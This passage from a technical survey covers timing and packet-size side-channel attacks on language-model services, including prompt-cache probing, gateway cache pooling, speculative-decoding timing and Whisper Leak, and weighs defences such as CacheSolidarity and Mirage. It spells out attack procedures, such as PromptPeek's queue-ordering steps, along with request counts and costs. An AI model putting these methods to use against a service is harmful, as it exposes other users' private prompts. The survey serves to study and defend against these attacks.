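The audit detected prompts that the researchers had planted. To read a stranger's prompt, an attacker would have to guess the next token, find out which guess is in the cache, add it to the text and repeat. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed. One more cached token saves too little time for them to have detected it reliably, and a single wrong token makes every later guess useless.

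Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because sending a guess puts it in the cache, so the second reply is fast whether or not the victim ever sent those words. Similarly, an attacker who times ECDSA signatures gets only one sample per nonce.

Wu and colleagues got around this on a laboratory server with an attack they call PromptPeek. They ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU with SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. When requests are queued, SGLang by default first serves those whose opening tokens have the longest match in the cache. PromptPeek exploits this rule so that a one-token difference visibly changes the order of replies.

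Suppose the victim has sent "Write to my doctor about the results" and the attacker has already worked out "Write to my". For simplicity, let each word be one token.

1. The attacker's own language model suggests likely next words, such as "boss", "doctor" and "sister".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in something improbable ("Write to my %"), then the three candidates, then a second group of dummies. The first dummies keep the server busy, so the other requests have to queue.
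3. Once the server has processed a dummy, all the waiting dummies match four tokens in the cache. "Write to my doctor" also matches four, thanks to the victim. The other two candidates match three.
4. The server answers the dummies and "doctor" in the order in which they arrived, and leaves "boss" and "sister" until last.

A candidate is correct if its reply arrives between the replies to the two groups of dummies. As in Van Goethem and colleagues' attack on web servers, the attacker compares the order of replies and does not need a precise clock.

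Wu and colleagues tried to recover three collections of prompts. In one series of tests, the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. In another, the attacker knew the template and looked only for what the user had filled in.

| Collection | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses per prompt | Fully recovered, template known | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 templates with blanks | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
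| 153 role descriptions | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

The attack's headline success rate of 95% for unknown prompts includes partial recoveries. The attacker recovered 31% to 90% of the prompts in full, depending on the collection. Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. The beginning of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses when the attacker had no background knowledge.

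The number of guesses also understates the traffic because it excludes dummy requests. The server processed up to 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 dummies before the candidates and more than 16 after them. In these tests the attacker sent one candidate at a time, so each guess required at least 34 dummies, bringing the total to roughly 33,000 to 170,000 requests per prompt.

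These tests had only one victim and one processor. A public service may send the attacker's guess to a different processor from the victim's prompt, a problem Wu and colleagues left for later work. They reported the attack to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. ByteDance, which employed three of the researchers, acknowledged it. When the paper appeared, the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

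Newer versions of vLLM, another widely used serving program, make reconstruction much harder because they match prompts in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>83</sup> possible blocks. But Addagada points out that an attacker may already know almost the whole block. If a bank's assistant uses a fixed sentence around an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities. An attacker who only wants to know whether the assistant has recently handled a specific account needs to check only one possibility.

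Addagada counts this as a single request, which seems too few for an attacker who relies on timing. The fixed part of the prompt is already cached, so the attacker has to detect the time saved on one block. On Addagada's server, that would be about 1 ms, compared with 117 ms for a whole prompt.

### Gateways that pool their customers

By late 2025 most providers kept different customers' caches separate. This doesn't protect people who reach a provider through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which gives its users access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter normally passes on requests under its own credentials, so the provider treats them as coming from one customer.

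*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the live service in November and December 2025 with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. For each route, Fahey collected 250 pairs of cache hits and misses, alternating between the two. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long and shared their first 95%. Fahey used the same test and threshold as Gu and colleagues, and recorded how many cached tokens the services reported.

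None of the three providers showed sharing between two accounts that contacted it directly. Through OpenRouter, all three showed some:

| Provider | Probability of the timing result without sharing | Requests with reported cache use |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | Not reported |
| Groq | 0.002 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | 4.8% |

Timing alone revealed sharing only at Fireworks, where the average time to first token fell from 428 to 386 ms. OpenAI's 4.8% was far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for a detection, but random prompts of this length can't match by accident. The sharing disappeared when users gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

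Fahey's direct tests also show that timing can be an unreliable test for caching. When one account sent both prompts to OpenAI, the service reported cache hits, but the response times didn't reveal them. A year earlier, Gu and colleagues had detected caching in the same model with the same number of samples. In a direct test of Groq, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones.

Fahey detected a match with a planted prompt. According to the paper, an attacker could go on to reconstruct other users' prompts, but Fahey didn't attempt this. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, then didn't respond to the invitation.

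In *KeyPooling* (August 2026), Sun, Cai and colleagues extended the test to 28 model listings on OpenRouter. They found sharing between accounts for 12, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. None of the five open-source gateway programs they examined kept customers apart by default, and all five leaked for both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a credential.

On one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted in a second account. The text carried 16 bits of information, equivalent to a choice among four candidates at each position. They repeated the guesses in a parallel history containing only the attacker's requests, to distinguish the victim's cache entries from the attacker's own. The attack came closer than the earlier work to reading an unknown prompt from a live service, but it mainly used the reported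 number of cached tokens, which is exact, instead of response times.

Services usually cache only long prompt beginnings, often of at least 1,024 tokens. An attacker can know some of these beginnings because coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor put long public instructions in front of whatever the user types. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such beginnings, all longer than 1,024 tokens.

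Provider rules limit what a gateway can do about this. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace when customers use its service directly, but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. A gateway with more than 100 customers therefore has to attach each customer's identity to the cache entries in some other way.

### Timing another user's answer

An Internet provider or Wi-Fi operator can attack without sending any prompts, because it sees when each encrypted packet of an answer passes and how large it is. Carlini and Nasr (2024) gave an early demonstration of what such an observer can learn from the timing in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*.

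The attacks exploited shortcuts that produce predictable text faster. The best known is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The large model keeps the guesses that come before the first wrong one, which it replaces with the right token. Suppose the small model takes 4 ms per token and a step of the large model takes 40 ms. Guessing and checking five tokens then takes 60 ms. If all five are right, the user receives a token every 12 ms on average, but if the first is wrong, the user receives only one token in those 60 ms. Text therefore arrives in quick bursts when it is easy to predict and more slowly when it is not.

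Carlini and Nasr first tested five such methods on their own server. The observer could almost always tell which of two known prompts a user had sent. After about ten messages, the observer could also distinguish a conversation about medical symptoms from one about programming 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

The researchers then watched traffic to live services. In the first test, the user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. For the OpenAI models, the observer learned the typical timing from 250 answers to each prompt, then classified another 500.

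| Live service | What the observer learned | Data used | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Which of two prompts | Timing | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Which of two prompts | Timing | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Which of two prompts | Timing and size | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Medicine or programming | Timing and size | 79% and 82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Which of ten languages | Timing and size | 49% and 48% | 10% |

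Timing alone did poorly against Claude because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens into one packet. The observer could use the packet's size to work out how many tokens it held, and from that the time per token. On the ChatGPT website, the original method stayed below 30%. Carlini and Nasr then switched to a neural network that used packet sizes as well as timing, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the sizes.

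The leak grew as OpenAI optimised its models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard prompts equally fast, while the April 2024 version answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard ones. The timing patterns also changed, so an observer would have to keep collecting new training data. After about a month, an attack trained on GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, although the attacks on Claude still worked.

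An attacker who can also add text to the victim's prompt, such as the maker of an app built on someone else's model, can learn more. On a laboratory server, Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in the prompt and added a question about its first digit. They looked for a wording so awkward that the small model always answered "no" while the large one usually answered correctly. If the guessed digit was right, the two models disagreed and the second token came late. Ten rounds of automatic rephrasing raised the rate at which the attack revealed the answer from 56.2%, with the plain question "Is the first digit in the number X?", to 97.2% with the best wording.

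*Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the total duration of an answer to estimate its number of tokens, which can depend on a private detail such as the language of a translation. The attack inferred such a detail in 74.7% of cases against the live GPT-4o service over the Internet, compared with 86.9% for an attacker who knew the exact number of tokens.

Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. As a defence, they proposed sending one packet at fixed intervals, leaving it empty if no token is ready. They estimated that an interval of 80 ms would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 ms.

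### Whisper Leak: how much comes from timing

Packet size is often a more serious leak than timing. The ciphers in modern TLS hide a message's content but not its length, so if a service sends one token per packet, an observer can work out the length of every token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in commercial model services, describes a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

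*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured separately how much the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal about a question's subject. The two Microsoft researchers sent live services 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and 11,716 questions about other subjects. They recorded the encrypted answers from 28 models and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions, keeping some wordings only for testing.

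The table gives the best average precision among the three classifiers for a selection of models. Guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
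| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the best result was above 97%, and packet size accounted for nearly all of it. Timing alone never exceeded 86% and did better than size for only four models, three of them versions of Gemini, whose packets each contained many tokens. Whisper Leak is therefore mainly a packet-size attack, although timing alone did reveal some information about the topic.

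The observer learns whether a conversation is about one topic chosen in advance. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well this would work for mass surveillance, assuming 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The evidence for this projection is thin. The reported precisions imply that the test contained only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among them would have lowered the projected precision at that level from 100% to 4.5%. The result shows that false alarms are uncommon, but showing that they are rare enough for mass surveillance would require far more conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also urge caution about the projection, though they expect more training data to strengthen the attack.

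The researchers began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined or never replied. All the attack measurements in the table predate these fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the attack's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current methods. But the padding does not change the timing, and an attack using only timing had reached 81.8% on that model.

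Grouping tokens reduces both leaks. In simulations based on the recorded traffic, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets at random intervals lowered that model's score to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

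## How strong the inference timing signal is and how many queries it requires

A cached prompt can shorten a language-model service's response time by tens of milliseconds, thousands of times the timing difference that exposed RSA keys in 2003. But these response times also vary by tens of milliseconds, and the number of samples an attacker needs depends on the ratio of the caching difference to that variation.

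| Attack | Timing signal | Jitter | Samples | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, 2003 | 2.5 µs | 23 µs after filtering | 5,600 per bit, 1.4 million per key | Same machine, and up to half a mile away |
| Lucky Thirteen, 2013 | 0.6 µs | About 2 µs | 128 per guess, 8.4 million for two unknown bytes | On the path, one switch from the server |
| Marvin (NSS), 2023 | 5 µs | Below about 11 µs | 100 per question, 16 million per message | Same machine |
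| Prompt cache (Fireworks through OpenRouter), 2025 | 42 ms | About 44 ms | About 24 of each kind per question | Across the Internet |

Only the first jitter figure was measured directly. It is the standard deviation of a median of seven samples on the server's own machine. The Lucky Thirteen figure is inferred from how often a single sample revealed a 2.5 µs difference. The Marvin figure is the most jitter that would still let an attacker detect a 5 µs difference by averaging 100 samples. The totals for Lucky Thirteen and Marvin are projections, because the researchers did not complete either attack on these servers.

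The last row uses Fahey's live test, in which caching a prompt saved an average of 42 ms. The probability Fahey reported implies that, at the cutoff time that best separates cached from new replies, the shares that had already arrived differed by about 36 percentage points. If both sets of reply times follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart, which puts the jitter at about 44 ms. The signal is 17,000 times as large as OpenSSL's, but only about nine times as large relative to the jitter.

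### The ratio on a server with real users

For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the sample-count formula reduces to 21.6 divided by the square of the signal-to-jitter ratio. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this ratio on a working vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model. Real users used the server throughout, and Abu Bakar added artificial clients that sent requests continuously.

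| Added clients | Signal ÷ jitter | Samples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 490 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 3,200 |

With only two clients, the attack needed almost 14 times as many samples. The ratio's further decline is less certain because the differences between two, four and eight clients were within the statistical error, and the true ratio with eight could have been zero.

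The ratio also varied widely without added clients. It was 1.13 in Abu Bakar's first experiment and 0.25 in a later one on the same server, perhaps because the real users were busier. That drop raises the number of samples needed from 17 to about 350. An attacker who can choose the time of day would pick a quiet period. A researcher who tests only a quiet server will therefore overestimate the danger at other times.

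### What makes the signal larger or smaller

The signal is the processing time saved on the matching tokens, so it grows with the length of the match and the work per token, and shrinks on faster hardware. On the A100 server that Addagada measured, a match of 2,119 tokens saved 117 ms and one of 1,447 tokens saved 65 ms. In their audit of commercial services, Gu and colleagues could recognise cached prompts about equally well at any length above roughly 1,000 tokens, but did no better than guessing as the length approached zero.

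Short matches are a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a prompt word by word. If the time saved is proportional to the length of the match and the jitter stays the same, Fahey's result for a match of 3,891 tokens implies the following:

| Additional matching tokens | Signal | Samples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3,891 | 42 ms | 24 |
| 1,000 | 11 ms | 360 |
| 100 | 1.1 ms | 36,000 |
| 16 | 0.17 ms | 1.4 million |
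| 1 | 0.011 ms | 360 million |

The proportions are rough, and Gu and colleagues' steady results above 1,000 tokens suggest that real services don't follow them exactly. But the proportions explain why Gu and colleagues failed to detect one extra token and why Wu and colleagues compared the order of replies instead.

The timing signal tends to be stronger in larger models because they do more work per token. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, timed models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest showed almost no difference between cached and new prompts, while the larger ones showed a clear difference even for fairly short matches. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested an existing attack that guesses the next token from 467 candidates. It succeeded 6% of the time against a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 33% with 8 billion and 92% with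 14 billion. On the live Fireworks service, however, Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. A provider may well run its larger models on more processors, which would cancel some of the effect.

**Hardware.** Pennas and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 and on Nvidia's newer H100. The H100 processed new prompts much faster, which made the timing gap significantly smaller but didn't eliminate it. A 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s still showed a clear gap, so faster hardware protects users only if providers don't use it to run larger models. Addagada repeated the measurement on a slower chip, the Apple M4, with a 3-billion-parameter model. A match of 781 tokens reduced the time to first token from 1,861 to 173 ms, saving about 40 times as much time per token as on the A100.

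**Load and batching.** A serving program processes several users' requests together in a batch and adds new ones as it runs. A probe may have to wait to join the batch, and then shares the processor with the other requests. Pennas and colleagues found that at high request rates these delays made cached and new prompts nearly indistinguishable for every model and on both kinds of processor. They describe this as effectively eliminating the leak, which is true for an attacker with a few samples. But the cache still saves the same work, so more samples could in principle reveal the difference.

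Intermittent load weakened the signal more than steady load. Abu Bakar compared the response times for the same text before and after it entered the cache. The cached reply was faster in 70% of pairs with no added load, 53% when other requests overlapped the probes about 60% of the time, and 58% when they overlapped almost all the time. This is likely because intermittent traffic often slows one reply in a pair and not the other. The same pattern appeared when Abu Bakar alternated between the conditions, so a gradual change during the day probably didn't cause it. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

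### Why 24 samples are hard to get

An attacker can query a server a million times without changing its RSA key, but each probe of a prompt cache adds the attacker's own text to the cache. Yan and Zhang found that when the attacker sent the same candidate again, the timings had a 50% chance of ranking a random hit as faster than a random miss, the same as guessing. When they artificially removed the attacker's own entries and kept the victim's, the chance was 97.5%.

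The attacker often gets only one useful sample each time the victim sends the prompt. At the ratio in Fahey's test, the best guess from a single sample would be right about 68% of the time. Some services leaked far more. On Replicate, Gu and colleagues could almost always identify a cached prompt from a single reported processing time.

System prompts, the fixed instructions that an application puts before every user's message, are an exception because an attacker can make the application cache them again at any time. This makes them nearly as convenient a target as a private key. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked a chatbot over a local network. They first used the chatbot normally, which cached its instructions, and then tested guesses directly. Gu and colleagues still doubted that the attack was a practical threat, because it ran without Internet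 delays, needed the cache cleared between repeated measurements, and took more than 200 measurements per token on average.

The number of guesses also differs from RSA. Each answer about an RSA prime halves the range that contains it, but a cache probe usually confirms or rules out only one candidate. Suppose a medical prompt contains one of 500 names followed by one of 500 conditions, as in Yan and Zhang's tests. Repeatedly halving the 250,000 combinations would identify the right one in 18 answers. If the cache matches token by token, the attacker can find the name before starting on the condition, so 1,000 guesses are enough. If it matches only whole blocks and both words fall in the same block, the attacker may have to try all 250,000 combinations.

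Even rare errors matter when the attacker makes this many guesses. According to Abu Bakar, Song and colleagues' method recognised 99% of cached tokens and wrongly accepted 0.3% of uncached ones. Among 1,000 candidates for the next token, it would produce about three false matches alongside the right one. An attacker can check a recovered RSA key with an equation, but can check a guessed token only by seeing whether it leads to further matches.

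Laboratory attacks must try many candidates to find each token. Yan and Zhang tested OptiLeak, a 2026 attack that sends candidates in batches and compares the order of the replies. Without a defence, it found 24% to 29% of the sensitive tokens within 100 candidates, 39% to 49% within 1,000, and 68% to 82% within 10,000. These rates are probably optimistic because Yan and Zhang tested only the batch that contained the right token, so false matches in other batches could not mislead the attack.

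A prompt-cache attacker, by contrast, needs no algebra and doesn't have to recover the whole text. Someone who already has a confidential document may only want to know whether a competitor has submitted it. They need to test only one candidate, and the signal is large because a long document produces a long match.

### Expiry, rate limits, price and detection

Many services keep cached entries only briefly. Pennas and colleagues list lifetimes of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI and 5 minutes for Amazon Bedrock, while Google lets customers keep entries for up to 30 days and vLLM sets no limit. Fahey waited half a second between requests to avoid rate limits. At that pace, trying 10,000 candidates once each takes 83 minutes, longer than an entry normally lasts at OpenAI unless the victim keeps using it. Splitting the requests across several accounts would be faster. According to Addagada, InputSnatch,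 a 2024 attack on prompts with a known template, extracted a disease 62% of the time and a description of symptoms 13.5% of the time under realistic limits on rate and time.

Price is a much smaller obstacle. The chat models that Gu and colleagues audited cost $0.05 to $0.25 per million prompt tokens in 2024, so a 5,000-token probe cost 0.025 to 0.125 cents. Their most expensive tests used about 34 million tokens and cost $1.69 to $8.44 each, mostly for the simulated victim's requests. At the same prices, 1.4 million 5,000-token probes would cost $350 to $1,750.

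Attack traffic is easier to detect than to deter by charging for requests. Cache probes are valid requests, unlike attacks on RSA, which produce many failed handshakes. But an attacker searching for a secret has to try many different continuations of the same beginning within a short time, which ordinary users seldom do. Yan and Zhang's defence checks for this pattern in about 6 µs per request. An attacker who asks about only a single document or account does not produce it.

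### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user, but this can lose much of the benefit of caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a reuse rate of 25% between users in a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 7% within one user's prompts. In a second collection, the rates were 63% and zero. These results contradict Gu and colleagues, who recommended separate caches and expected them to keep most of the benefit because different users would rarely send prompts with long matching beginnings. Applications that send the same instructions for every user also lose much of the benefit.

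| Defence | Measured cost | What stays exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | First token 2% to 46% later at moderate load, over three times as late near capacity | Nothing between separate users | Real servers, and commercial services in coarser form |
| CacheSolidarity | Within 5% to 10% of full sharing | A correct first guess, and secrets at the very start | Speed measured on vLLM, most attacks simulated from collected prompts |
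| Mirage | 1.5% on public prompts, 418 ms instead of 151 ms during an attack | One guess per user | Attacks on SGLang, per-user counting only simulated |
| Delaying every sensitive reply | 417 ms instead of 149 ms | Very little | SGLang |
| Separating caches only where prompts diverge | An estimated 7% of the time saved by caching | Not measured | Calculation |

The delay from using separate caches depends mostly on the model and the load. Chu and colleagues measured delays of 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang measured a delay of about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They also tested a server near its capacity with 64 customers whose prompts began with the same sensitive text. The time to first token rose from 542 ms with a shared cache to 1,858 ms with separate ones, because the server had to process the same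 text again for every customer.

#### CacheSolidarity

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, keeps a shared cache but records who created each entry. Suppose two customers send the same instructions followed by different names. When the second customer's request reuses the cached instructions, CacheSolidarity marks the last entry the two requests share. After that, customers can reuse entries past the mark only if they created them. A third customer who guesses the name the first customer sent still gets the instructions from the cache, but the server computes the rest again whether the guess is right or wrong.

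This bookkeeping adds 0.007 ms per request, and replies arrived up to 30% sooner than with separate caches. Pennas and colleagues then took prompts from four public collections and used a language model to guess the private details. CacheSolidarity protected 96% of the prompts. It can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, or one that the attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the beginning of that prompt. On average, 3.2% of the prompts were open to such a first guess, which is all an attacker needs to confirm a single value.

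A second weakness is CacheSolidarity's option to turn its protection off when load makes cached and new prompts hard to distinguish. The administrator sets how much the two timing distributions must overlap before this happens. Pennas and colleagues suggest 20% to 40% for services where speed matters most. If hits and misses are equally common, the best possible guess from one timing sample is right 90% of the time at 20% overlap and 80% of the time at 40%. These settings would therefore leave the cache unprotected while a single probe still worked well. In the researchers' own test, attacks stopped succeeding only when the setting was about 60%.

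#### Mirage and delayed replies

Yan and Zhang's Mirage also keeps the shared cache, but hides the time it saves. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the sensitive beginning of a prompt. The first gets a reply at normal speed, but if a second follows soon afterwards, Mirage holds back replies until about 97% of uncached replies would have arrived. The processor works on other requests in the meantime, so the delay doesn't reduce the server's capacity. In the test near capacity, the time to first token was 611 ms, a third of the time with separate caches.

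The delay has to cover the whole answer, because the gaps between later tokens on an unprotected 8-billion-parameter model were enough to rank a cache hit above a miss 90% of the time. Mirage therefore shifts every token by the same amount. The delay also has to be long enough. Yan and Zhang tried a shorter delay that imitated the spread of ordinary uncached replies and averaged 10 ms instead of 35 ms, but an attacker could still rank hits above misses 67% of the time. With the longer delay, this fell to 53%.

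In tests, Mirage reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. Most tests processed one request at a time, which favours the attacker, but tests with 16 at once gave similar results. False alarms are a bigger concern. When Mirage kept one count for all users, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests that continued the same sensitive beginning in different ways, by about 60 ms each. Separate counts for each user removed these delays, but only in a simulation. They also give every authenticated account its own free guess, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open many accounts. A provider can remove the free guess by delaying every sensitive reply, but this raised the time to first token for an ordinary visitor from 149 to 417 ms.

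#### Defences without a live test

Addagada proposes letting customers share the cache for a common preamble and separating their caches from the point where their prompts diverge. At that point, the server would mix a secret value for each customer into the cache's lookup key. For a 2,000-token preamble and a private ending of 119 tokens, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41 ms, compared with 33 ms for a fully cached prompt and 150 ms for a new one. vLLM can already mix in such a value, but only from the start of the prompt, which prevents all sharing between customers. In Addagada's simulation of clearing the cache at the end of each session, two kinds of attack still succeeded in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials, because an attacker can probe while the victim's session is open.
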